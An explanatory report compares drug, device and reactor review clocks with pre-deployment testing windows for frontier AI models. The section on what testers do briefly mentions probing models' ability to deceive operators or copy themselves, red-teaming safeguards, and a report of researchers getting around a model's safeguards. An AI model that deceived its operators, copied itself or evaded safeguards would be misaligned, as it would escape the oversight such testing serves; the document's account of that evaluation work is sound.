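# Statutory review clocks as a model for pre-deployment testing of frontier AI

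## What a review clock is and who tests frontier models

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first send its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For a standard application with a new active ingredient, the agency's published goal is to decide within ten months of the end of a sixty-day check of the file. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, face no such requirement. Government testers may get access to a model a few weeks or days before launch, but only because the developer agreed to provide it.

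The drug timetable is a review clock, a fixed period within which a reviewing body must decide on a submission or has told applicants to expect a decision. Regulators of medical devices and nuclear reactors also use review clocks. The nearest equivalent in AI is pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the developer test a model before its release. The testing window is the number of days between those testers' first access and the release. Policy writers have proposed fixing the length of this window, following the example of the older regulators. The number of days is only one part of a review clock, and arguably not the most important, so how much AI testing can copy from those regulators depends on the other parts.

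### The four parts of a clock

A review clock may start when the application arrives or after an acceptance review, which checks that the submission is complete enough to work on. Without that check, a company could submit an incomplete application to secure an early date and supply the rest later.

A review clock also has a set length and rules for pausing it. Many agencies stop the clock while the applicant answers their questions, so a 90-day review can take much longer than 90 calendar days. Either taxpayers pay for the reviewers, or applicants and licence holders do through a user fee. If an agency's applications double and its staff stays the same size, it will miss deadlines or review less carefully, whatever the law requires. The last part is the default rule, which sets out what may happen if the deadline passes without a decision. The most permissive version is default approval,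 which lets the applicant go ahead if the reviewer has not objected in time.

Suppose a law gives an agency 90 days to decide on new insulin pumps, and a manufacturer submits one on 2 March. The agency spends 15 days on acceptance review, finds the file complete and starts the clock on 17 March. On day 40, which is 26 April, a reviewer notices that the battery was tested only up to 35 degrees and asks for data at higher temperatures, which stops the clock. The manufacturer needs 35 days to run the tests, so the clock resumes on 31 May with 50 days left, and the deadline falls on 20 July. A decision that day would use all 90 days on the clock but come 140 days after the manufacturer submitted the pump.

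Now suppose the fee covered three reviewers, one of them left in June, and on 20 July nobody has finished reviewing the alarm software. Under default approval, the pump can go on sale the next morning anyway. If the law instead keeps the pump off the market until the agency decides, the manufacturer and any patients who would have been better off with the pump keep waiting, and the agency faces some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The period is 90 days under both rules, so a proposal for "a 90-day review" doesn't settle who is harmed when the review runs late unless it also states the default rule.

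### Deadlines, goals and voluntary windows

The pump law contains a statutory deadline, a time limit written into legislation. Much of what people call the FDA's statutory clock is instead a performance goal, a time limit that the agency has promised to meet in a set share of cases, without a legal duty to meet it in each one. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* lists the goals for drugs. PDUFA is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay towards their own reviews. Congress requires the agency to discuss the goals with the industry and other interested groups, and the agency sends Congress the resulting goals in a letter.

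The ten-month figure comes from that letter, in which the agency commits to meeting it for 90 percent of standard applications. Drug law also sets a time limit, but the agency publishes its results against the goal dates. The best-known review clock is therefore only partly statutory, because the statute provides for the fees and requires negotiation, while the goal dates are commitments reached through that negotiation.

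A promise of this kind allows for some lateness by design. The FDA counted 3,691 actions on fiscal year 2024 submissions and met all ten of its review goals. At 90 percent, about 370 of those actions could have been late without the agency missing any goal. For fiscal year 2025 submissions, it was meeting eight of the ten goals at the end of September 2025, with 1,672 submissions still under review. The agency can also meet a goal without approving a drug, because it promises to "review and act", and a letter turning down the application in its present form counts as acting.

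Non-binding deadlines for drug review are tolerable, at least for safety, because the system's binding rule, the ban on selling without approval, keeps the drug off the market in the meantime.

A voluntary window comes with no such ban. The developer decides when access begins, and access ends at launch. One US example is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. It directs agencies to design a framework for access of "up to 30 days" to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. Under that wording, thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave three days of access would still meet the framework's terms.

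Review-time goals for drugs exist largely to protect applicants from a slow reviewer, since the reviewer can hold the product back. Nothing obliges the developer of a frontier model to wait for testers, so a fixed testing window would mostly have to protect the testers from a developer that moves too fast. A time limit designed for the first purpose may not serve the second, and one that binds only the testers would not, because the developer could still release the model before they finish.

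### Who can refuse and who can only advise

The FDA reviews drugs, vaccines and many medical devices before they reach the US market. It can refuse to approve a new drug, and it can refuse to file an incomplete application, in which case the ordinary review does not begin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and the use of nuclear materials in the United States. A company needs the NRC's permission to build and run a power reactor, and the NRC can withhold that permission or attach conditions.

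The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can do none of this. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, and it tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the center had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they renegotiated. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. As of May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*; some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide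 it, but Congress had passed none.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It is larger than most bodies of its kind, and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the new body as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for release decisions and said its evaluations would not designate any system as safe. Three years later it still had no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

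The lack of that power had consequences in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was because the model was available only to a set of US organisations. A drug regulator in the same position could have refused to let the product into the country. UK AISI had no such power, and its director reported the gap to Parliament.

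Members of Parliament have since proposed to change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a separate regulator, rather than UK AISI, to hold those powers. The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment, and the institute would supply technical evidence, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. A fair argument for the split is that developers who now show the institute unreleased models and share details of how they build them might become more guarded if the same people could block a launch. The argument against it is that a regulator without its own testers would depend on another body's timetable. This is only a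 proposal so far, and at the start of December 2026 the British government was still asking companies to cooperate and offering them the institute's help, according to the statement in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The US government has power over frontier models outside CAISI, though the legal basis for it is disputed. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign staff inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented, noting that the department had for years taken the view that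 remote access to software is not an export. A customer challenged the step in court, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners (selected organisations that receive a model before the general public does) from the restriction on Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The 18-day episode is evidence that the US government can stop a frontier model, at least until a court rules otherwise, but it is poor evidence that the government can run a review. Commerce acted after the models were in use, in response to a report that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, rather than at the end of a scheduled examination.

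Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. But the designation only determines which models participating developers are asked to share, and it carries no power to refuse a release.

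### What testers do before a release

Developers test their own models and produce most of the evidence about new systems. The case for outside testing is that nobody else can verify those results, as the UK government argued when it set up its institute, and that developers have no common standard for producing them.

Capability tests measure what the model can do in areas where misuse or loss of control would be serious. A tester might give the model a practice computer network and a set of hacking tools, ask it to reach a protected file, repeat the attempt many times and compare the success rate with that of earlier models or human specialists. Other tests concern biology and chemistry, or the model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines. The difficult part is elicitation, which means prompting the model, giving it tools and tuning it to bring out what it can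 do. If the model fails, the task may be beyond it, or the testers may have set it up badly. The British founding paper already listed evaluators' underestimation of models as a research problem. Testers with two more weeks can try more set-ups, and failure after fifty serious attempts is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after five.

Safeguard tests check whether the protections around the model hold up under attack. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers attack either the complete product or a single filter, using automated tools and handwritten prompts. Developers can change a safeguard late in the process, so testers who attacked an earlier version may have learned little about the one that is released.

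Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities from testers, since a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen doesn't reveal how much it knows about it. For this reason, developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Tests of these versions indicate what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its safeguards, and they are the closest thing to a measurement of the underlying hazard. Assessing the risk to the public from the released product requires safeguard tests as well. Testing only the ordinary version, for however long, would leave the model's capabilities partly unknown.

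The testers then report their findings to the developer, who may repair a weakness, add a filter, delay the launch or do nothing. NIST says its agreements aim for "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities. Officials may thus learn of a problem before the public does, but under these agreements the company decides whether to release the model.

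All of this has to fit inside the testing window, whereas a drug company finishes its experiments before the FDA's clock starts. The FDA expects complete reports of the major clinical trials in the original submission and will not agree to accept them later, so it spends its ten months mainly reading, checking and inspecting evidence that took the company years to produce. AI testers receive a model and must run many of the experiments themselves, so a 30-day testing window is tighter than it looks when compared with a drug review ten times as long.

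## How the drug, device and nuclear clocks run

### One drug application from start to finish

The FDA's ten-month goal gives its reviewers about a year with a new drug's file, and the agency and the company usually start talking before that year begins. If the FDA has never approved the drug's active ingredient, its goals letter for 2023 to 2027 strongly encourages a meeting at least two months before the company applies, to settle what a complete application will contain. The two sides can agree that a few pieces will follow within 30 days of the rest. For example, the company could send 15-month shelf-life data late if the application already included 12-month data, or the audited report of an animal study if reviewers already had the final draft. If other parts are missing, or the agreed pieces don't arrive in time, the FDA can refuse to file the application.

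The application arrives on 5 January. The FDA has 60 days, until 6 March, to decide whether it is complete enough for a full review. The ten months run from 6 March, so the goal date is 6 January 2027. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, reviewers start work when the application arrives, although the official count starts only when the filing period ends.

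The FDA gives priority review to drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The goal for these reviews is six months from the filing date, which is eight months from the day the FDA receives the application. For drugs with no new active ingredient, the goals are still ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, but they count from the day of receipt, so reviewers have two months less.

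Several smaller deadlines fall inside the ten months. By day 74 (20 March), the FDA aims to send the company a letter listing any problems found in the filing check and setting out a planned timetable. The timetable includes the date of the reviewers' internal mid-cycle meeting and a first indication of whether the agency will consult an advisory committee of outside experts. If the meeting takes place on 10 August, the FDA's project manager will generally call the company by 24 August to discuss the significant issues so far, any major safety concerns and any further information the reviewers want. The reviewers will not have reached a decision by then, and the company will have more than four months to prepare answers.

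A late-cycle meeting follows, generally no later than 6 October, three months before the goal date. The FDA intends its reviewers to have completed their primary and secondary reviews by then, and it sends the company a memo on the substantive problems at least ten days before the meeting. If an advisory committee will discuss the drug, it should meet by 6 November and at least 12 days after the late-cycle meeting. Inspectors aim to finish their work at the factories, laboratories and trial sites by 5 November, which leaves two months to deal with whatever they find. The main analysis therefore gets about nine months of the year, and the last three are largely for discussing and fixing problems.

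The company and the agency can agree to drop some of these contacts or add others. A company that receives a refusal to file can still insist on a review. It then keeps its goal date but loses the mid-cycle call and the late-cycle meeting, and the FDA generally won't read amendments or ask for more information. The company would have almost no chance to influence the decision, which is a fairly strong reason to submit a complete file the first time.

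### A major amendment moves the date

Suppose the company submits the full report of another safety trial on 20 October. The FDA calls such a large addition a major amendment and may extend the goal date by three months, in this case to 6 April 2027. It may also extend the date if the company submits a major reanalysis of an earlier trial, or if the FDA finds it must inspect a factory that the company left off its list.

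The FDA allows itself only one extension in each review cycle. Except in rare circumstances, it is supposed to use the extension only when the new material could fix a deficiency and lead to approval in the same cycle. The clock keeps running while the company prepares the material, and the extension adds three months to the review however long the preparation took.

A standard application with one three-month extension reaches its goal date 15 months after it arrives, which was also the median time to approval for standard applications in fiscal year 2023. The FDA attributes the rise in the median partly to a larger share of applications with new active ingredients, many of which had three-month extensions. In fiscal year 2025 the medians were 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority applications, equal to the filing period plus the review goal. The medians cover all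 approved new drug and biologic applications, with or without a new active ingredient, and the FDA still treats those for the last three years as estimates.

The medians leave out applications that are never approved. Of the applications from fiscal year 2024, the FDA had approved 76 percent of priority and 68 percent of standard ones in the first review cycle, according to preliminary figures. The rest needed another cycle or had not been approved. Resubmitting after a rejection starts a new clock of two or six months, depending on how much has changed.

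For new active ingredients and original biologics submitted in fiscal year 2024, the FDA acted on time in 38 of 40 priority cases and 27 of 29 standard ones. Four more standard cases were still within their deadlines at the end of September 2025. These groups are so small that one more late decision among the 29 standard cases would have put the agency just under its 90 percent goal. The on-time rate for fiscal year 2025 submissions was 100 percent in both groups, but the FDA had finished only 18 of 39 priority cases and 4 of 30 standard ones, so it was too early to conclude much.

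The FDA does less well on procedural work, such as scheduling meetings and sending written responses, than on meeting its decision deadlines. For fiscal year 2024 it met 25 of its 32 procedural goals. An agency short of staff might well prioritize the final deadline, which applicants and investors watch most closely, and let some of the earlier meetings and responses run late.

RBC Capital Markets found a sharp increase in missed FDA action dates in the third quarter of 2025 and warned that staffing and inspection problems could continue to affect review timelines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). This may be consistent with the FDA's own numbers, because the agency groups applications by the year they arrived, whereas RBC looked at a single quarter. A handful of late decisions can also look like a surge when the usual number is close to zero.

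### The 180 days in the statute

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA 180 days after a new drug application is filed either to approve it or to offer the applicant a hearing on whether it can be approved. The agency and the applicant can agree on a longer period.

For the heart drug, 180 days after filing is 2 September 2026, four months before the goal date. A priority drug with the same filing date would have a goal date of 6 September, so the priority goal roughly matches the old statutory period. The standard goal is much longer than the statute's basic limit, but the provision for agreement allows the extra time.

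### Faster decisions with an earlier start

Some of the FDA's shortest review clocks depend on reviewers receiving part of the evidence before the clock starts. A pilot programme called Split Real Time Application Review covers promising new uses of existing drugs to treat serious conditions. The company sends complete datasets, trial protocols, headline results and proposed labelling about two months before it sends the final study reports. The FDA begins reviewing the first package at once, but starts the six-month clock only when the second arrives. It then aims to decide at least a month before the goal date. If it decides a month early, the clock shows five months, although reviewers have had much of the evidence for about seven.

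The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which the FDA announced in June 2025, also gives reviewers an early start. The agency promises selected companies a decision within one to two months of receiving the final application. Companies must send the manufacturing section and the draft label at least 60 days before that application, so reviewers have those parts for three or four months. Senior staff from several disciplines then discuss the case at a one-day meeting instead of passing it from office to office. The agency can take longer if the application is incomplete, the main trial's results are ambiguous or the review is unusually complex.

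The FDA named the first nine voucher recipients in October 2025 and announced the first approval that December, about two months after the application. The product was Augmentin XR, an antibiotic first approved in 2002, and the voucher was meant to support production in the United States. The approval is reasonable evidence that the FDA can move quickly on a familiar drug when it assigns senior people to the review, but weak evidence that two months would be enough for an unfamiliar molecule. The voucher has no counterpart to the 90 percent commitment in the goals letter, so a company whose review takes four months can't point to a missed target.

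### Device clocks count only some of the days

Medical devices have three main routes to market in the United States. Most use the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on sale. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as implanted heart valves, and requires the company to provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

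The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* is the device counterpart of the drug letter. MDUFA stands for the Medical Device User Fee Amendments. The agency promises to decide 95 percent of 510(k) submissions within 90 days, 70 percent of De Novo requests within 150 days, and 90 percent of premarket approval applications within 180 days, or 320 if it needs advice from an outside panel. As with drugs, the law also sets limits, including 120 days for De Novo requests and 180 for premarket approval. Even the 70 percent of De Novo requests that meet the FDA's goal can therefore take up to 30 days longer than the statute allows.

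The device goals run in "FDA days", the calendar days on which the agency has the submission under review. Acceptance works differently than it does for drugs. The FDA takes up to 15 days to check that 510(k) and premarket approval submissions contain the main parts. For premarket approval, it then decides within 45 days of receipt whether to file the application. If the submission passes, the count starts from the day it arrived, so the time spent checking counts toward the goal. If the company had to send missing parts first, the count starts from the day those parts arrived.

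Of 69 premarket approval submissions in fiscal year 2024, six failed the FDA's first check on their first attempt. The 69 include requests for major changes to approved devices. Five of the six later passed, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). FDA days don't include the weeks those companies spent completing their files.

Once the review is under way, the FDA aims in 95 percent of cases to contact the company about the substance of the submission within 60 days for a 510(k) and 90 days for premarket approval. It either lists the deficiencies or says it has found none. Reviewers and companies can settle small matters, such as a missing drawing or the wording of a label, by phone or email while the clock runs. Only a formal letter asking for additional information stops the clock.

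A reviewer short of time could abuse this rule by asking one question, waiting for the answer and then asking another. The FDA has therefore agreed that a deficiency letter must follow a complete review and list every deficiency. A supervisor checks each letter before it goes out. Later questions must concern the company's answers, unless the reviewers find they missed an important new issue of safety or effectiveness. This exception is needed so that reviewers can raise a dangerous fault missing from the first letter, but it makes the protection depend on the judgement of the agency's own managers.

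### From 171 FDA days to 320 calendar days

In fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), the FDA filed 64 premarket approval submissions that did not need a panel. By 30 June 2026 it had decided 63 of them, after an average of 171 FDA days. The companies spent another 149 days on average answering the agency's letters, so the average time from arrival to decision was 320 days, by the FDA's count. The agency met its 180-day goal in about 97 percent of these cases.

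A device with those average figures that reached the FDA on 1 February 2024 would have received its decision on 17 December. If the agency had never stopped the clock, it would have made the decision on 21 July, after the same number of FDA days. The time to July is a fair measure of how long the FDA took, but a company planning a launch or a patient waiting for the device needs to know the time to December.

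Total times also varied widely around the average. A fifth of the 63 submissions took at least 463 days, and the slowest took 591. FDA time varied far less, with more than half of the decisions coming between day 178 and day 180. The office for cardiovascular devices averaged 174 FDA days and 244 total days on its 19 decisions, while the office for eye, breathing and dental devices averaged 180 and 325 on its seven. Company time made up nearly all of the 81-day difference in total time, though with only seven cases in the second group, a few slow companies could account for much of it.

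The figures record who held the file, not whether the questions were necessary, so they don't show that all the company time was the applicants' fault. Some applicants may have left out tests they should have done, and others may have received a demanding letter that a different reviewer would not have sent. Submissions from fiscal year 2025 averaged 240 days in total, a large apparent improvement, but 13 of the 86 were still open in June 2026. Unfinished cases tend to be the slow ones, so the average will probably rise as the FDA decides them.

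Not every decision in this count is an approval. Eight of the 63 from fiscal year 2024 were "not approvable", and the FDA can also call a device "approvable", which means the company still has something to do before it can sell the device.

### Amendments and total-time goals for devices

A company can also slow a device review by sending major new material that the FDA didn't request. If it does this before the first substantive contact on a premarket approval application, the FDA extends the clock by the number of FDA days already used. An amendment on day 80 would move the 180-day goal to day 260, giving the FDA a full 180 days from the amendment. After the first contact, the extension is 75 percent of the time since filing, so an amendment 120 days after filing would add 90 days. The drug system adds the same three months however late the material arrives. The device rule adds more time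 for later material, which seems fairer to reviewers who have to redo work they had nearly finished.

The agency and the industry know that FDA days can make a slow process look quick, so they also set goals for average total time, for which they share responsibility. For premarket approval, the goal fell from 290 calendar days to 285 for submissions from fiscal year 2025 onwards. For 510(k) submissions it fell from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2025, and it stays at 112 until 2027 unless the agency earns extra fee revenue for going faster. De Novo requests have no total-time goal.

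These averages leave out some of the slowest cases. From fiscal year 2024, the FDA drops the highest and lowest 2 percent of total times for 510(k) submissions. For premarket approval, it drops 5 percent at each end and averages the result over three years. Trimming keeps an outlier from distorting the average, but a company with an unusual device should expect its review to take longer than the published figure.

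Independent figures show longer review times. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank BTIG put the average time to 510(k) clearance at roughly 156 days in the first half of 2026, seven or eight days longer than before. The average for premarket approvals was nearly 599 days, up from about 402 in 2025, though BTIG attributed much of the jump to a few outliers among only 23 approvals. BTIG's figures cover devices that reached the market in one half-year, while the FDA's cover submissions received in one fiscal year, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, 156 days is much longer than 112 days or the 90 days in the headline goal.

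The next agreement would change little. The draft for 2028 to 2032 keeps the total-time goal for premarket approval at 285 days and lowers the goal for 510(k) decisions from 128 days to 112 over the five years, according to MedTech Dive. The 510(k) goal would be 16 days longer at the start of the new period than at the end of the old one.

The device programme also has a clock for advice before submission. A company can ask the FDA whether its planned tests would be adequate, and the FDA aims to answer in writing within 70 days or five days before any meeting, whichever comes first. Its goal is to meet that deadline for 90 percent of requests, and the goal covers up to 4,300 requests a year. The agency intends to stand by its answer unless the company changes its plans or an important new question of safety or effectiveness comes up. Much of the work that makes a 90-day review possible may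 therefore happen before the 90 days begin.

### How the reactor clocks start and stop

A reactor review also begins with an acceptance review. If the application passes, NRC staff docket it, meaning they formally enter it for review and set a schedule. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to set performance measures and milestone schedules for licensing work. The agency responded with generic milestone schedules, which give a standard duration for each type of application. The generic schedule for a power reactor construction permit is 36 months.

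That period ends with the final safety evaluation, the staff's written findings on whether the proposal meets the safety rules. The commissioners still have to hold a hearing and vote before the company gets its permit. A 36-month NRC schedule is therefore not directly comparable to a ten-month drug goal, which ends with the agency's answer to the applicant. The schedules are goals rather than legal limits on each case, and staff can set a new date if, for example, the applicant responds late to their questions.

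TerraPower's application to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, shows that a review can finish well ahead of schedule. The company applied at the end of March 2024, and the NRC accepted the application in May. The staff planned to finish the safety evaluation in 27 months, by August 2026, which was nine months less than the generic schedule. They later set an earlier date and finished in early December 2025, about 18 months after acceptance. One quick review doesn't show that the NRC could work as fast on many applications at once. The permit covers only construction, so TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

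Congress added firmer limits in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, but only for a narrow group of applications. They apply to combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, when the NRC has already approved the design and the site has or once had a commercial reactor. These are the easiest cases, and they get the shortest statutory clock: the NRC must complete its technical review within 18 months of docketing, finish any hearing within 24 and make its final decision within 25.

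President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 goes much further. It tells the NRC to replace its generic schedules with fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and at most one year for a final decision on the continued operation of an existing reactor. The order backs the deadlines with caps on the hourly fees that the agency can recover. It gave the NRC nine months to propose rules to implement these changes and 18 months to finalize them, making the final rules due in November 2026.

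The order and the ADVANCE Act both set an 18-month clock, but the clocks start and end at different points. The Act's clock runs from docketing to the end of the staff's technical review. The order's clock runs from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision, so it also covers the hearing, the vote and perhaps the acceptance review. The Kemmerer review was fast but would still have missed the order's limit. The 18 months ended in late September 2025 if counted from the application, or in late November if counted from acceptance. On both dates, the staff had not quite finished and the commissioners had yet to vote.

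The order allows the NRC to stop the clock only when the applicant has failed to do its part. That is stricter than the device rule, under which any formal deficiency letter stops the clock. But the NRC and the applicant may disagree about whether the applicant has failed. If staff ask for a new analysis of how a reactor would behave in an earthquake, the applicant may see the request as the reviewers' afterthought, while staff may see the missing analysis as the applicant's failure. Someone has to settle that disagreement to determine whether the deadline has passed.

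The table compares the main clocks. Its last column mixes medians, averages and single cases, so it gives an idea of each process but cannot be used to rank the agencies.

| Product | What starts the clock | Nominal length | Permitted pauses or extensions | Latest actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, standard review | End of the 60-day filing period | 10 months, in 90% of cases | One three-month extension per cycle | Median 12 months from receipt to approval, all standard applications, fiscal year 2025 |
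| New drug, priority review | End of the 60-day filing period | 6 months, in 90% of cases | One three-month extension per cycle | Median 8 months from receipt to approval, all priority applications, fiscal year 2025 |
| Drug with a national priority voucher | Final application, after early delivery of some parts | 1 to 2 months | Longer if the file is incomplete, the results are ambiguous or the case is complex | About 2 months for the first approval, December 2025 |
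| Device, 510(k) | Receipt of an acceptable submission | 90 FDA days, in 95% of cases | Stops for a formal request for information | About 156 days on average, first half of 2026 (BTIG) |
| Device, De Novo | Receipt of an acceptable request | 150 FDA days, in 70% of cases | Stops for a formal request for information | – |
| Device, premarket approval without a panel | Receipt of a submission complete enough to file | 180 FDA days, in 90% of cases | Stops for a major deficiency letter; longer after an unsolicited major amendment | 320 days on average, of which 171 FDA days, fiscal year 2024 submissions |
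| Reactor construction permit, generic schedule | NRC acceptance of the application | 36 months to the safety evaluation | Staff can set a new date | About 18 months to the safety evaluation, Kemmerer, December 2025 |
| Reactor combined licence, approved design on an existing nuclear site (ADVANCE Act) | Docketing | 25 months to the final decision | – | – |
| New reactor under Executive Order 14300 | First required step in the process | 18 months to the final decision | Only for the applicant's failure | Final rules due November 2026 |

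## What deadlines do to the speed and safety of decisions

### Faster reviews and two possible reasons

The FDA's average review time for a new drug fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Between those dates, PDUFA introduced review deadlines and gave the FDA drug companies' money to hire more reviewers. Either change could have made reviews faster, so a government that copied only the deadlines might not get the same improvement.

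Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied how staffing affected review times, using 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff, and the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. At that rate, about 425 extra staff would explain the whole 14-month fall, and the FDA's drug centre grew by more than 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005. The calculation is crude, since the thousandth extra reviewer probably saves less time than the hundredth, but it is a reason for caution about crediting the deadlines with most of the gain in speed.

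More reviewers should shorten reviews in general, whereas a deadline should concentrate approvals near a particular date. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern in 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients, approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the hazard of approval, the chance that a drug still under review gets approved in that month. If 50 drugs are waiting at the start of a month and the FDA approves ten, the hazard is 20 percent. They adjusted for staff numbers at the drug centre and for differences between the largest companies.

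Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month 6 as in month 4, and twelve times as likely as in month 8. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and ten months after 1997, and the peak in approvals moved with it from month 12 to month 10. Neither month had a peak before PDUFA. Staff numbers can't easily explain that pattern. The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA approvals, but it is less clear how much they shortened the average review.

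The bunching also extended past the deadlines. The hazard for priority drugs was still high in month 7, and standard drugs under the ten-month deadline had a second peak in month 13. That is three months after the deadline, so some of the second peak probably consists of drugs whose deadlines the FDA had extended after a major amendment.

### What patients gained from the speed

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that PDUFA was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, with $7 billion to $11 billion going to drug producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. They estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed all of those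 withdrawals to PDUFA and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. In a related calculation, Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, against a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion.

The accuracy of this upper bound depends on the count of deaths used to calculate it. Philipson and colleagues used reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, which leave out many cases. For Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent of those were fatal, as they assumed, even the lower figure means almost 39,000 deaths. If each victim lost just a year and a half of life, the loss from Vioxx alone would exceed the 56,000-year bound.

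The FDA disputed the Vioxx estimate, and nobody knows whether a longer review would have kept the drug off the market. But the example suggests the favourable balance could easily reverse, since one mistake with a very popular drug can outweigh years of earlier access to others. The gains also come from the whole PDUFA package, including the extra staff, so they don't show what deadlines achieve alone.

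### Why the final weeks might be the weak ones

People notice immediately when an agency misses a deadline, and under PDUFA the agency risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. It may not discover for years, if ever, that it approved a drug too hastily. Managers who respond to these incentives will tend to finish reviews on time and accept a somewhat higher chance of a mistake. They also have less reason to hurry a late case than one that can still meet its deadline, because the late case no longer counts towards the goal.

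A reviewer short of time might correctly approve a drug but allow too high a dose or miss a harmful interaction with another medicine. The FDA approves a drug at particular doses, for particular patients and with particular warnings, and much of the work on the label comes at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained about rushing to finalize labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers.

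Carpenter and colleagues found some support for the second complaint. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with deadlines were less likely to have gone to an advisory committee than those without. Drugs approved close to the deadline also seemed less likely to have gone to a committee than drugs approved at other times, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The FDA's current timetable puts inspections and committee meetings about two months before the goal date, which should leave less work for the last few weeks if everyone keeps to it.

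### The 2008 finding and the larger follow-up

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn brought the question to wide attention in 2008, when they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the result in the same journal a few months later. The 2012 follow-up covers a longer period, describes its methods in more detail and adds several checks, so it is the better guide to what the data support.

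For the safety analysis, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs with new active ingredients that were approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before with drugs approved at any other time. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of drugs already approved for the same disease and the company's record of earlier approvals. The main outcomes were boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) added after approval, and withdrawals for safety reasons. The ranges in the table are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

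| What happened after approval | Drugs in the analysis | Ratio, near-deadline approvals to others | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 337 | 3.3 (odds) | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 337 | 6.9 (odds) | 1.5 to 32 |
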